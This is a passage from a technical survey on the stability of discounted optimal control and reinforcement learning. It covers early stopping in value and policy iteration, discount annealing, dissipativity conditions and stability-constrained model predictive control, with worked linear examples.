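| Full-cost | Q, P, R, K | above 1/3 | above 0.334 | 0.97 to 1 |
| Input | Q, P, R, B | above 1/3 | above 0.315 | 0.30 to 1 |
| Exact | Q, P, R, K, A, B | above 1/3 | above 0.311 | 0 to 0.02, and 0.12 to 1 |

With one state variable, every positive quadratic is a Lyapunov function for a stable closed loop, so in the running example the full-cost test succeeds whenever the optimal policy is stabilising. With two variables, the test can miss almost all of the discount factors for which the policy is stabilising. In the last column, the optimal policy is stabilising for every γ above 0.12, but V⋆ does not fall at every step until γ reaches 0.97. The input test covers most of the range between these two values, but only the exact test covers the range below 0.02.

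Better tests also need more information. A learner that has an estimate of P can apply the state-cost test without a model. The exact test requires A and B, and anyone who knows those can compute the eigenvalues instead of applying the test.

### Stopping value or policy iteration early

The results so far concern the exact optimal policy, but an algorithm usually stops before reaching it. Fortunately, the argument for C < 1/(1 − γ) has some slack. Gaitsgory and colleagues consider a policy whose action satisfies

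ℓ(x, u) + γV⋆(x⁺) ≤ V⋆(x) + ε(x).

The policy is still stabilising if its error ε(x) is at most δV⋆(x), with δ < 1/C − (1 − γ). In the running example, the limit on δ is 14% at γ = 0.9 but under 1% at γ = 0.76. An error that does not shrink near the target, such as a constant error, gives practical stability instead.

Value iteration is the repeated application of the Bellman operator to a guess V₀, with Vᵢ the result after i rounds. Granzotto, Postoyan and colleagues (2026), in *Value iteration with stopping criterion*, study what happens if the algorithm stops once |Vᵢ₊₁(x) − Vᵢ(x)| ≤ c(x) for a chosen tolerance c. The action that attains the minimum then satisfies

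ℓ(x, u) + γVᵢ(x⁺) = Vᵢ₊₁(x) ≤ Vᵢ(x) + c(x),

which has the same form as the inequality for an approximately optimal policy, with Vᵢ in place of V⋆. Under controllability and detectability assumptions like those above, and for γ above a threshold of the type 1 − a₀/b₀, they prove that the algorithm stops after finitely many rounds and that the tolerance determines the kind of stability:

- A constant tolerance, the usual choice in practice, gives semiglobal practical stability. The neighbourhood that the state may not leave shrinks with the tolerance.
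- A tolerance proportional to the state cost, c(x) = θxᵀQx for LQR, gives exponential stability if θ is small enough.

For the running example at γ = 0.9, starting from V₀ = 0, the successive gains are 0, 0.95, 1.45 and 1.56. The policy after two rounds still lets the state grow by 5% per step, and the policy after three is stabilising. The proportional tolerance guarantees stability for θ below 1 − (1 − γ)B ≈ 0.58, which the algorithm reaches in round four. Fixing the number of rounds in advance takes more rounds. N rounds from V₀ = 0 amount to planning N steps ahead, for which Moldenhauer and colleagues require 1 − B(1 − γ) > B²e^(−N/B), or 15 rounds in this example.

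Granzotto and colleagues also test a nonlinear system, x₁⁺ = x₁ + u and x₂⁺ = x₂ + u³, for which their theory requires γ > 13/14 ≈ 0.93. For θ = 0.001, the algorithm stops after 19 rounds with a constant tolerance and after 38 with a proportional one, which gives the stronger guarantee. The theory assumes that each round is exact, but the experiment used a grid of 501 × 501 states, so the guarantees do not strictly apply to it, and they apply even less to a neural network approximation of Vᵢ.

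Policy iteration alternates between computing the cost Vᵢ of the current policy and choosing, in every state, the action that minimises ℓ(x, u) + γVᵢ(x⁺). Without discounting it needs a stabilising policy to start from, since otherwise the first cost is infinite. With discounting it needs only a policy whose discounted cost is finite. De Brusse and colleagues show that after i rounds

Vᵢ(x) − V⋆(x) ≤ γⁱ [V₀(xᵢ) − V⋆(xᵢ)],

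where xᵢ is the state that the optimal policy reaches from x after i steps. The gap shrinks both because of the factor γⁱ and because xᵢ approaches the target. This yields an explicit number of rounds after which the policy is stabilising.

The nonlinear example is the nonholonomic integrator, a standard model related to vehicles that cannot move sideways. The initial policy multiplies one coordinate by 16/15 at every step, so the guarantee of finite cost requires γ < 0.88. The optimal policy is provably stabilising for γ > 0.77. γ = 0.86 meets both conditions, and at that value 20 rounds are enough for exponential stability.

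There may be no γ that satisfies both limits. In the running example, doing nothing has finite cost only for γ < 0.25, but the optimal policy is stabilising only for γ > 1/3. So at any fixed γ for which the algorithm can start, it converges to a policy that is not stabilising.

### Discount annealing

Raising γ during learning, as in the methods described earlier, avoids this problem. Perdomo, Umenberger and Simchowitz (2021), in *Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods*, turn the idea into an algorithm with a proof, which they call discount annealing. It needs no model of the system, only a simulator that returns the cost of trying a given feedback. Let J(K, γ) be the discounted cost of u = −Kx, averaged over random starts, and let n be the number of state variables. For a linear system the algorithm runs as follows:

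1. Start with K = 0 and a γ small enough that J(K, γ) is finite.
2. Improve K by policy gradient, which repeatedly moves K a small step in the direction that lowers J(K, γ), until the cost is within n of the minimum.
3. Keep K fixed and search for a larger discount factor γ′ ≤ 1 at which J(K, γ′) is between 2.5 and 8 times J(K, γ).
4. Continue from step 2 with γ′. Once γ = 1, run policy gradient a final time and return K.

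γ can rise in every round because a near-optimal feedback has a stability margin. It stabilises the scaled system √γ(A − BK) with room to spare, so its cost stays finite at a slightly higher γ. If P is the undiscounted Riccati solution and tr(P) is the sum of its diagonal entries, each round multiplies γ by at least (1 + 1/(128 tr(P)⁴))². The number of rounds is therefore at most about 64 tr(P)⁴ log(1/γ₀), where γ₀ is the initial value. The returned feedback is exponentially stabilising, and the number of simulated trajectories grows only polynomially with the size of the problem parameters. This solved a problem that *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* had left open, namely how policy gradient could find its own stabilising starting point.

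The bound on the number of rounds is very loose. In the running example with γ₀ = 0.2, it is about 33,000, but the earlier calculation from the same starting value reached a stabilising gain after only one increase of γ. One increase is also enough under the search rule in step 3, which allows any γ′ between 0.39 and 0.48, and the algorithm could then go straight to γ = 1.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that changing the cost matrices cannot replace annealing, because when γ < 1/4 no choice of cost makes the optimal discounted policy stabilising for every stabilisable system. For a system with two state variables in which A is diagonal with entries 0 and 2, given any positive definite Q and R and any γ < 1/4, there is an input matrix B for which the system is stabilisable but the optimal discounted policy is unstable.

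For nonlinear systems, discounting is no longer equivalent to scaling, so the algorithm needs trajectories of the damped system x⁺ = √γ f(x, u). A software simulator can produce these, but a physical machine generally cannot. The guarantee also holds only in a small neighbourhood of the target.

The experiments went further than this guarantee. The task was to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart, with four state variables and one force as the action. In 20 trials, with training started at distances between 0.1 and 0.7 from the target, the algorithm always found a stabilising policy within nine rounds. Training at distance 0.7 gave a region of attraction that contained a ball of radius about 0.77. The radius was 0.70 for the optimal LQR feedback for the linearised system and 0.51 for a robust controller designed for worst-case disturbances. Annealing probably did better because it trained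 on the nonlinear dynamics. At a training distance of about 0.75, however, some trials diverged even with damping, so policy gradient had no usable gradient.

Later work has mainly tried to reduce the data or information the method needs. *Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* first identifies the directions in which the uncontrolled system grows, then anneals only in those directions, which helps when a large system has few unstable directions. *Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods* treats systems whose full state the controller cannot observe. De Brusse and colleagues describe another variant that uses the full-cost test to decide how far to raise γ.

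All these methods use a low discount factor only as a starting point. If the objective itself is discounted, annealing to γ = 1 solves a different problem. In the running example with a true γ of 0.1, the annealed gain K ≈ 1.62 has a discounted cost of 3.67 from x = 1, while stabilising gains just above K = 1 have a discounted cost of about 2.22.

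## Rewriting a discounted problem as an undiscounted one

Most stability results in control theory assume γ = 1. To use them on a discounted problem, Zanon and colleagues move the discounting into the stage cost, which gives an undiscounted problem with the same optimal policy. They intend this for model predictive control (MPC), which at each step uses a model to plan over a finite horizon and applies only the first action. Undiscounted MPC has well-established stability guarantees. Bahari Kordabad, Zanon and Gros point out in *Equivalence of Optimality Criteria for Markov Decision Process and Model Predictive Control* that with discounting, the closed loop can be unstable for some γ even when the planner's costs meet the usual stability requirements.

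### The modified stage cost

The new stage cost is

ℓ̃(x, u) = ℓ(x, u) − (1 − γ) E[V⋆(x⁺)],

where V⋆ is still the optimal value function of the discounted problem. The discounted Bellman equation minimises ℓ + γE[V⋆(x⁺)] over u. An undiscounted Bellman equation with the new cost minimises ℓ̃ + E[V⋆(x⁺)], which is the same expression. V⋆ therefore solves both equations, with the same optimal actions.

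This does not settle the matter, because an undiscounted Bellman equation can have several solutions. We need to look at the total cost of a whole trajectory. Let

Δ(x, u) = ℓ(x, u) + γE[V⋆(x⁺)] − V⋆(x)

be the extra discounted cost of taking action u once and acting optimally afterwards. Reinforcement learning researchers call it the advantage. It is zero for an optimal action and positive for any other. The new stage cost is then V⋆(x) − E[V⋆(x⁺)] + Δ(x, u). When we add it up over N steps without noise, each intermediate value V⋆(xₖ) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

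Σ ℓ̃(xₖ, uₖ) = V⋆(x₀) − V⋆(x_N) + Σ Δ(xₖ, uₖ).

With noise, the same holds for expected values.

Adding V⋆(x_N) as a terminal cost makes the total V⋆(x₀) + Σ Δ(xₖ, uₖ). Its minimum is V⋆(x₀), and only discounted-optimal actions attain it. This result, the finite-horizon theorem of Zanon and colleagues, holds for any horizon N and any γ, provided the expected values stay finite over those N steps.

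The theorem shows that an undiscounted planner can represent the discounted optimum, so a learning algorithm can search for suitable costs. The rewriting does not solve the problem, since both costs contain V⋆, which is the solution. The theorem also neither requires nor guarantees stability. In the running example at γ = 0.1, an undiscounted planner with this stage cost and terminal cost chooses K ≈ 0.27, and the state diverges as before.

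### Dropping the terminal cost

Infinite-horizon stability results usually have no terminal cost, so the effect of the term −V⋆(x_N) on the optimal policy must vanish as N grows. Zanon and colleagues assume that, under the discounted-optimal policy, E[V⋆(xₖ)] converges to a finite constant v∞ that is the same for every starting state. The undiscounted total of ℓ̃ under that policy is then V⋆(x₀) − v∞. In their infinite-horizon theorem, they prove that the discounted and rewritten problems have the same optimal policy and that their value functions differ only by v∞.

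They call the assumption a weak form of stability because it rules out lasting oscillation and the growth in V⋆ that can occur even when the discounted total is finite. For a noise-free linear system with positive definite P, the assumption is equivalent to stability, because xₖᵀPxₖ tends to zero only if xₖ does.

But the assumption concerns the value of the state, which may not depend on where the state is. With the effort-only cost ℓ = u² from earlier, V⋆ is zero everywhere, so the assumption holds trivially even though the state doubles at every step. The rewritten cost is also identical to the original, so the theorem is correct but implies nothing about stability.

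Under persistent noise an undiscounted total is normally infinite, and the rewriting deals with this too. If the running example has noise of variance w, the new stage cost is

ℓ̃(x, u) = x² + u² − (1 − γ)P(2x + u)² − Pw.

The constant Pw offsets the recurring cost of the noise, so the long-run average of ℓ̃ under the optimal policy is zero. Zanon and colleagues prove that this policy is "bias optimal" for ℓ̃, meaning that it minimises the total cost in excess of the long-run average. This total includes the cost of the initial transient, which does not affect the average.

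The infinite-horizon theorem needs one more restriction. The assumption covers only the discounted-optimal policy, but −V⋆(x_N) also appears in the total of every competing policy, where it rewards divergence. Take γ = 0.5, for which the discounted optimum of the running example is stabilising and the assumption holds. Doing nothing has the stage cost

ℓ̃(x, 0) = x² − 0.5 × 3.56 × 4x² ≈ −6.1x²,

so its total goes to −∞ as the state doubles. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues, who extend the theorem to planners with an inexact model, write this leftover term out in their proof but minimise only the other terms. In the running example the theorem is correct if we compare only policies that keep the state bounded. A bounded state with a finite total must converge to zero, and the leftover term then vanishes.

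### What goes wrong at γ = 0.1

For γ < 1/3 the discounted optimum of the running example diverges, so the infinite-horizon assumption fails. At γ = 0.1 the rewritten cost is

ℓ̃(x, u) = x² + u² − 1.378(2x + u)².

If we look for a value function of the form Sx², the undiscounted Bellman equation becomes

S = 1 + min over K of { K² + (S − 1.378)(2 − K)² },

which has two solutions.

| | S | Gain K | Growth factor 2 − K | Discounted cost from x = 1 |
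|---|---|---|---|---|
| With terminal cost V⋆ | 1.53 | 0.27 | 1.73 | 1.53 |
| Without it, stabilising policies only | 3.85 | 1.42 | 0.58 | 3.13 |
| Best stabilising gain for the discounted cost (limit) | – | 1 | 1 | 2.22 |

Zanon and colleagues match the two solutions to the problem with and without the terminal cost. The second solution, K ≈ 1.42, is stabilising but does not solve the stability-constrained problem, because its discounted cost is about 41% higher than that of stabilising gains just above K = 1.

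This gain follows from the telescoping sum. Under a stabilising policy, V⋆(x_N) tends to zero, so the total of ℓ̃ is V⋆(x₀) plus the undiscounted sum of the advantages Δ. In the running example, Δ is proportional to (u + 0.27x)², the squared departure from the discounted-optimal action. With v = u + 0.27x, the system becomes x⁺ = 1.73x + v with a cost proportional to v², which is the effort-only problem with a growth factor of 1.73 instead of 2.

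For a growth factor a > 1, Bertsekas gives the best stabilising linear policy for that problem, and its closed loop is x⁺ = x/a. Here the factor is 1/1.73 ≈ 0.58. So the faster the discounted optimum diverges, the faster this policy brings the state back. The policy's gain rises to 1.5 as γ tends to 0, although the best stabilising gain for the discounted cost stays at the limit K = 1 for every γ up to 1/3. Discounting gives later departures less weight, so a slow return adds little to the discounted cost, whereas the undiscounted sum weights every departure equally and so favours a quick return.

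The first solution is also sensitive to small errors in the terminal cost. Each further step of planning multiplies such an error by about three. If the stage cost is correct but the terminal cost is 1% too high, a planner with a horizon of ten steps already chooses K ≈ 1.42. If the terminal cost is 1% too low, the planning problem has no finite minimum once the horizon reaches five steps.

The equivalence can therefore be used to recover a discounted optimum that is stabilising, but not to find the best stabilising policy when the optimum is unstable. To find that policy, a learner has to keep the discounted objective and impose stability separately, as Zanon and colleagues do with MPC.

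### Strong discounted strict dissipativity

The infinite-horizon theorem assumes a form of stability, so it cannot prove that a policy is stabilising. *A New Dissipativity Condition for Asymptotic Stability of Discounted Economic MPC* (Zanon and Gros, 2021) gives a condition that can prove this. The condition builds on dissipativity, the standard tool for costs that need not be lowest at the state where the system should settle, such as energy bills or lost production.

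For γ = 1, a problem is strictly dissipative if there is a storage function σ, with σ = 0 at the target, such that

ℓ(x, u) + σ(x) − σ(x⁺) ≥ α(‖x‖)

for every allowed state and action. As before, α is zero at zero and increasing, and we shift the cost so that it is zero at the target. Summed along a trajectory, the added terms telescope to σ(x₀) − σ(x_N). If the state converges to the target, only σ(x₀) remains, which no policy can influence. The storage function thus turns the cost into one that penalises distance from the target, without changing the best convergent policy. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) concludes that stable problems with economic costs are really target-tracking problems with a modified cost. It also notes that the condition does not apply to discounted problems in this form.

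The usual discounted version puts γ in front of the second storage term:

(1) ℓ(x, u) + σ(x) − γσ(x⁺) ≥ α(‖x‖).

The discounted sum of the added terms again leaves only σ(x₀), provided that γᵏσ(xₖ) tends to zero. But (1) does not imply stability. Any stage cost that already penalises distance satisfies it with σ = 0, and the running example does so for every γ, including those at which the optimal policy diverges. Gaitsgory and colleagues therefore combine (1) with their bound C < 1/(1 − γ), applied to the modified cost. Zanon and Gros replace that bound with a second inequality for the same σ:

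(2) ℓ(x, u) + σ(x) − σ(x⁺) − (1 − γ)V⋆(x⁺) ≥ α(‖x‖).

This is the undiscounted condition applied to the rewritten cost ℓ̃. They call the pair strong discounted strict dissipativity.

The proof uses Z = V⋆ + σ as a Lyapunov function. Write ℓ̂ for the left-hand side of (1). Z is the lowest discounted total of ℓ̂, and since ℓ̂ ≥ α(‖x‖), Z is positive away from the target. Its Bellman equation gives Z(x) = ℓ̂ + γZ(x⁺) under the optimal action, so

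Z(x⁺) − Z(x) = (1 − γ)Z(x⁺) − ℓ̂.

Inequality (2) means that the right-hand side is at most −α(‖x‖). So the first inequality makes Z positive, and the second makes Z decrease at every step.

In the running example we can take σ(x) = −3x². Inequality (1) then holds exactly when γ > 1/3, and (2) holds for every γ except 1/3. Together they give the true threshold, with the Lyapunov function Z(x) = (P − 3)x². At γ = 0.1 we can see why neither is enough alone:

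- With σ = −3x², only (2) holds. Z is about −1.47x², which does fall at every step, but only because it becomes more negative as the state diverges.
- With σ = 0, only (1) holds. Z is V⋆ itself, which is positive but triples at every step.

Zanon and Gros report the same pattern for the pair of coupled doubling systems. With a standard solver, they find a quadratic σ that satisfies both inequalities at γ = 0.334, where V⋆ is not a Lyapunov function, and even at γ = 0.3109, the edge of stability. Below that value, the solver can still satisfy either inequality alone, but not both.

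Both conditions must hold for every allowed action, although the proof that Z falls uses (2) only for the optimal one. In the undiscounted case, this requirement is only slightly restrictive, because under mild controllability assumptions strict dissipativity is necessary for stability as well as sufficient. Zanon and Gros leave open whether the same is true with discounting. For a linear system with a quadratic σ, requiring the inequalities only for the optimal action is equivalent to the exact test of de Brusse and colleagues.

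The theorem also assumes that states and actions stay within closed, bounded sets. Zanon and Gros warn that without such constraints the optimal policy may be unstable even when both inequalities hold. For example, under the effort-only cost, with V⋆ = 0 and σ(x) = −x², both inequalities hold for every γ > 1/3, yet the state doubles at every step. The proof fails because γᵏσ(xₖ) grows in magnitude as (4γ)ᵏ instead of tending to zero, so adding σ changes which policy is optimal.

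Condition (2) is hard to check because it contains V⋆. Condition (1) can be much easier to check. Grüne, Müller and colleagues (2020) show in *Strict dissipativity for discrete time discounted optimal control problems* that (1) holds for linear dynamics, a strictly convex cost and a bounded state space, with a linear storage function whose slope comes from the first-order optimality conditions at the steady state. They also show that, under suitable conditions, strict dissipativity of the undiscounted problem implies (1) for γ close enough to 1.

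The results above apply to exactly optimal trajectories. Grüne and Krügel (2021), in *Local turnpike analysis using local dissipativity for discrete time discounted optimal control*, show how the guarantee weakens for nearly optimal ones. If a trajectory's discounted cost is within δ of the optimum at the start, its remaining cost at step k can exceed the optimum from that point by up to δ/γᵏ. For γ = 0.9 and k = 100, that is about 38,000δ. A nearly optimal trajectory is therefore guaranteed to stay near the target only for a limited number of steps. *Functional Stability of Discounted Markov Decision Processes Using Economic MPC Dissipativity Theory* (2022) extends the two inequalities to systems with noise by replacing states with probability distributions.

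### How the steady state depends on γ

With an economic cost, discounting can also change where the system settles. Zanon and Gros prove that if both inequalities hold at some steady state, that state must be the steady state with the lowest rewritten cost ℓ̃. Because ℓ̃ contains (1 − γ)V⋆, it is generally not the one with the lowest original cost.

A simple model of economic growth, which Grüne and colleagues analyse, shows the difference. The state x is the capital stock, the action u is the capital kept for the next period, and people consume the rest of the output. With the values that Bahari Kordabad and colleagues use, output is 5x^0.34 and the stage cost is −ln(5x^0.34 − u), so more consumption means a lower cost. The optimal policy is

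u = 1.7γ x^0.34,

and capital converges to (1.7γ)^(1/0.66) from any positive start. This is 2.23 in the limit γ = 1, 1.90 for γ = 0.9 and 0.78 for γ = 0.5. The cheapest steady state under the original cost is 2.23 for every γ, but reaching it means giving up consumption early on. A planner who discounts the future more heavily saves less and settles at a lower level. Minimising ℓ̃ over all steady states gives the correct level for each γ.

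Here the closed loop is stable for every discount factor, and only the steady state changes. The same is true of a nonlinear example from Zanon and Gros, with dynamics x⁺ = 0.96x + 0.01u(1 − x) and cost −1.5u + 2ux + 0.1(u − 4)². Its steady state moves from 0.5 at γ = 1 to about 0.585 as γ tends to 0. If a designer has fixed the target in advance, the discounted policy is stable but converges to the wrong state.

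The system may also have more than one steady state where it can settle. Suppose it can stay in a state that costs 1 per step, or move to a state that costs nothing by incurring a one-time cost of 20. At γ = 0.9, staying forever costs 1/(1 − γ) = 10, so the optimal policy stays. At γ = 0.99, staying costs 100, so the optimal policy moves. Without discounting, it would move however large the one-time cost, provided it was finite, because the total cost of staying grows without limit. Grüne and Krügel explain that discounting can therefore make steady states with different costs stable under the same optimal policy, in which case the starting state determines which one the system reaches.

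They study such cases by requiring inequality (1) only near one steady state, and they find a lower and an upper bound on γ. If γ is above the lower bound, optimal trajectories that remain near the steady state converge to it. If γ is below the upper bound, optimal trajectories that start near the steady state remain there, because leaving gives no advantage. The theorem therefore guarantees local convergence for γ between the two bounds, but the lower bound can exceed the upper one, in which case it guarantees nothing for any γ.

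## Learning inside a predictive controller built to be stable

Zanon and colleagues impose stability on the discounted problem by using a model predictive controller as the policy. Learning adjusts the controller's parameters, subject to constraints that keep the controller stabilising.

### The planner as policy and value function

Let θ stand for all the adjustable numbers. For a state x and a first action u, the planner solves

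Q_θ(x, u) = min of { λ_θ(x) + Σ ℓ_θ(zₖ, vₖ) + T_θ(z_N) },

where the sum runs over the N steps of the plan. The planned states z and actions v start from z₀ = x and v₀ = u and follow the planner's model, zₖ₊₁ = f_θ(zₖ, vₖ). Limits on states and actions enter as constraints. The planner has its own stage cost ℓ_θ, a terminal cost T_θ for the last planned state, and an initial cost λ_θ that depends only on x. It does not discount.

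Q_θ approximates the action-value function Q⋆(x, u) = ℓ(x, u) + γE[V⋆(x⁺)], the discounted cost of taking u once and acting optimally afterwards. If the planner also chooses the first action, the minimum is an approximate value function V_θ(x), and the chosen action is the policy π_θ(x). Gros and Zanon (2019) proposed using MPC this way in place of a neural network in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*. *Computationally efficient Gauss-Newton reinforcement learning for model predictive control* (2025) points out that a randomly initialised network can need excessive training data. A planner can instead start from a rough model and a sensible cost.

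Q-learning tunes θ by comparing predictions with observed costs. After each real step it computes the temporal-difference error

τ = ℓ(x, u) + γV_θ(x⁺) − Q_θ(x, u)

and changes θ by ατ∇Q_θ(x, u), where α is a small step size. The error uses the true stage cost and the true γ, so the objective stays discounted even though the planner does not discount. The gradient is cheap, because it only requires differentiating the planner's cost and constraints at the plan it has already found. With a one-step plan and terminal cost pz² in the running example, the derivative of Q_θ with respect to p is simply (2x + u)².

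Policy gradient instead lowers the closed-loop cost J directly. It requires an estimate of the current policy's action-value function and the derivative of the planned action with respect to θ. This derivative comes from solving a linear system built from the planner's optimality conditions, but it can jump when a constraint becomes active or inactive. *Efficient Learning of Differentiable MPC Policies on the GPU via Smoothed ADMM* (2026) replaces hard constraints with a smooth barrier to avoid these jumps. It also addresses the other main difficulty, the computation needed to solve an optimisation problem for every action.

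### Terminal conditions

Replanning at every step does not guarantee stability. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) illustrates this with a one-step planner for a scalar system. In the running example, such a planner minimises x² + u² + p(2x + u)², which gives the closed loop

x⁺ = 2x/(1 + p).

It is stable only for p > 1. With p = 0 the planner does nothing, because its action can affect only the effort.

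The standard stability proof assumes an exact model and no discounting, and requires three things:

- The stage cost is zero at the target and at least α(‖x‖) elsewhere, where α is the usual increasing function.
- Every plan ends in a *terminal set* around the target. Some terminal controller κ keeps the state in this set and respects all limits there, which makes the set invariant.
- Inside the set, the terminal cost satisfies T(x) ≥ ℓ(x, κ(x)) + T(f(x, κ(x))), so under κ it falls by at least the stage cost.

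Suppose the planner has found its best plan from x and the system has taken the first step. Dropping that step and adding one step of κ at the end gives a valid plan from x⁺. The new plan saves the first stage cost. Its extra last step costs nothing overall, because the fall in T covers it. The best plan from x⁺ can only be cheaper, so

V_N(x⁺) ≤ V_N(x) − ℓ(x, u),

where V_N is the cost of the best N-step plan. V_N is therefore a Lyapunov function. The controller κ appears in the proof, but the system need never run it.

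The terminal set can shrink the region of attraction. Suppose the action in the running example must lie between −1 and 1, so no policy can stabilise the system from a state with |x| ≥ 1. If the plan must end exactly at 0, a one-step planner works only for |x| ≤ 0.5 and a five-step planner only for |x| ≤ 0.969. The controller κ(x) = −1.2x allows a larger terminal set, |x| ≤ 0.833, and the limits rise to 0.917 and 0.995.

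*Model Predictive Control for Constrained Linear Positive Systems on Graphs* (2026) rejects terminal conditions partly for this reason and partly because they make it harder to bound the gap to the optimal cost. It relies on a long enough horizon instead. In the running example without action limits or a terminal cost, a horizon of three steps is enough.

### From conditions to constraints on the parameters

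Zanon and colleagues turn the conditions into a set Θ of allowed parameters and restrict learning to that set. The lower bound on the stage cost must hold at every state and action, which means infinitely many constraints. Gros (2025) suggests two ways of handling these in *RL and MPC*: a convex stage cost, or sum-of-squares programming, which proves that a polynomial is non-negative by writing it as a sum of squares.

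For a quadratic stage cost with matrix H, a single LMI, H ⪰ εI with a small ε > 0, is enough. If the terminal controller is −K_f x, the terminal condition in the running example is

p ≥ (2 − K_f)² p + h(1, −K_f),

where h(x, u) is the planner's stage cost. Both conditions are linear in H and p, so standard solvers can enforce them.

These conditions are also stricter than necessary. With K_f = 1.2 and h = x² + u², the terminal condition requires p ≥ 6.78, although the one-step planner is stable for any p > 1. If the plan must end exactly at the target, as in Zanon and colleagues' chemical reactor simulation, the bound on the stage cost is enough under a mild controllability assumption.

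The initial cost λ_θ lets a planner with a positive definite stage cost match the value function of an economic problem. It plays the role of the storage function from the previous section, with its sign reversed, and changes the predicted value but not the chosen action. Gros notes that Q-learning therefore needs λ_θ, while policy gradient does not.

The proof also assumes that θ stays fixed. Changing a controller while it runs can destabilise a system even if every version is stabilising. For example, the closed loops

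F₁ = [0, 2; 0, 0] and F₂ = [0, 0; 2, 0]

each bring any state to zero within two steps, but alternating between them can quadruple the state every two steps. Gros and Zanon describe a cautious alternative, which is to learn on a copy of the controller and install the new parameters only after checking them.

### Q-learning on the running example

Zanon and colleagues test the method on the noise-free system x⁺ = 2x + u. They run Q-learning on 2,000 batches of 10 samples to adjust Λ in the initial cost Λx², the matrix H and the terminal weight p. They fix the terminal gain at K_f = 1.2 and set ε = 10⁻⁸.

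At γ = 0.1, where the best stabilising gains lie just above 1, the learned gain approaches 1 as the horizon grows but stays above it, which Zanon and colleagues attribute to the fixed terminal controller. We can calculate the size of this effect. The lowest gain comes from a stage cost close to (u + x)², which makes the action u = −x almost free. The terminal condition then requires p ≥ 0.2²/0.36 = 1/9. Each further planning step replaces p by p/(1 + p), which adds 1 to 1/p, and the gain after N steps is

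K = 1 + 1/(N + 9).

No other allowed H and p give a lower gain. The limit is 1.10 for one step and 1.02 for 40 steps. At γ = 0.1 and starting from x = 1, these gains have discounted costs of 2.40 and 2.26, compared with 2.22 in the limit K = 1.

If the terminal controller is updated along with the policy, the learned gain no longer depends on the horizon, only on ε and the solver's accuracy. In a second test with N = 40, Zanon and colleagues vary γ between 0 and 1. The learned gain matches the discounted optimum for γ > 1/3 and is close to 1 otherwise.

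### What a rich enough cost can do for a wrong model

Gros and Zanon prove that a planner with the wrong model can still produce the optimal policy if its costs compensate. Their planner uses the same discount factor as the original problem. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues give the undiscounted version, in which the terminal cost is V⋆ and the stage cost is

ℓ̂(x, u) = Q⋆(x, u) − E[V⋆(x̂⁺)],

where x̂⁺ is the next state that the model predicts. In a one-step plan the two V⋆ terms cancel, leaving Q⋆, whatever the model. Longer plans work by the telescoping argument from the previous section, provided V⋆ stays finite along the model's trajectories.

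Take the running example at γ = 0.9, where the optimal gain is 1.58, and give the planner the model x⁺ = 1.2x + u. An undiscounted infinite-horizon planner with the original cost x² + u² chooses K ≈ 0.79. The model's closed loop is stable, with factor 0.41, but the real state grows by 21% per step. The corrected costs are

ℓ̂(x, u) ≈ 9.98x² + 4.99xu + 0.58u² and V⋆(x) ≈ 4.16x²,

and they give K ≈ 1.58. This ℓ̂ is slightly negative for some actions, so it violates the stability conditions. Using the storage function −0.5x² changes it to about 10.2x² + 6.19xu + 1.08u², which is positive definite, and leaves the policy unchanged.

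The parametrisation is "rich enough" only if some θ makes the planner's stage cost equal ℓ̂ at every allowed state and action, and its terminal cost equal V⋆ throughout the terminal set. The constraints must also exclude the states and actions where these functions are infinite. Quadratic costs can meet these conditions for LQR, but Gros and Zanon say that no such θ exists in most non-trivial practical cases.

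Bahari Kordabad and colleagues compare quadratic costs with the required non-quadratic ones on a simulated pendulum with noise. Their planner uses a linear model and a ten-step horizon, and it initially assumes a pendulum length of 0.25 instead of 0.3. With quadratic costs, 500 steps of Q-learning bring its value function and policy closer to the optimum, but they do not match it. When they instead compute the non-quadratic costs numerically, both match the optimum up to numerical error.

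If learning can change every part of the planner, including its model, that model may no longer describe the system. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, warns that tuning only for closed-loop performance can sacrifice explainability, safety and generalisation. *Policy Optimization with Differentiable MPC* (2026) uses data to estimate the model, and separately tunes the other parameters by policy optimisation.

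Another option is to keep the original stage cost and learn only the terminal cost, as *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) does for highway driving. The planner must then use the same discount factor as the learned value function. Planning a few steps ahead corrects much of the error in the terminal cost. In the running example at γ = 0.1, each step of discounted planning multiplies a small error by about 0.30. However, the planner converges to the discounted optimum, which is unstable.

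### Tubes and learned noise sets

The stability proof covers the planner's model, not the real system. Tube-based robust MPC treats the difference between them as bounded noise. Zanon and Gros (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC*, combine it with learning. The planner assumes

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w, with w in a bounded set W,

and plans for w = 0. It also assumes that a feedback −Ke will correct the deviation e from the plan, so e⁺ = (A − BK)e + w. This confines the possible states to a "tube" around the plan.

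In the running example, let |w| ≤ 0.1 and K = 1.5. The deviation is at most 0.1 after one step, 0.15 after two and 0.175 after three, and always stays below 0.2. If the real state must satisfy |x| ≤ 1, the planner keeps its planned states within ±0.9, then ±0.85, then ±0.825, and so on. The terminal set must also stay invariant for every w in W.

With persistent noise the state converges to a set around the target. In general this is the smallest set that the feedback can keep the state in under every allowed disturbance. For noise of size w̄ in the running example, it is

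|x| ≤ w̄/(1 − |2 − K|),

or |x| ≤ 0.2 for the numbers above. With K = 1.05 the bound is 2, so the constraint |x| ≤ 1 rules that gain out. For γ < 1/3 the discounted cost favours gains just above 1, and these are the ones that bounded noise makes unusable. *Stability of data-driven Koopman MPC with terminal conditions* (2025) shows that convergence to the target itself is still possible if the model error shrinks in proportion to the distance from it.

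The learner does not know W in advance. Zanon and Gros describe it by linear inequalities, Mw ≤ m, and require it to contain every observed error:

M(xᵢ₊₁ − Axᵢ − Buᵢ − b) ≤ m for every sample i,

where b is a constant term in the model. Each learning step then lowers the usual learning objective subject to these constraints. Because W is convex, the learner only needs to store the corners of the smallest convex set around the errors. In the running example these are the largest and smallest errors. Changing A or B changes every error and loses this saving. The smallest possible W is not always the best choice, since a larger set that is tight in the directions that matter for the task can allow a lower cost.

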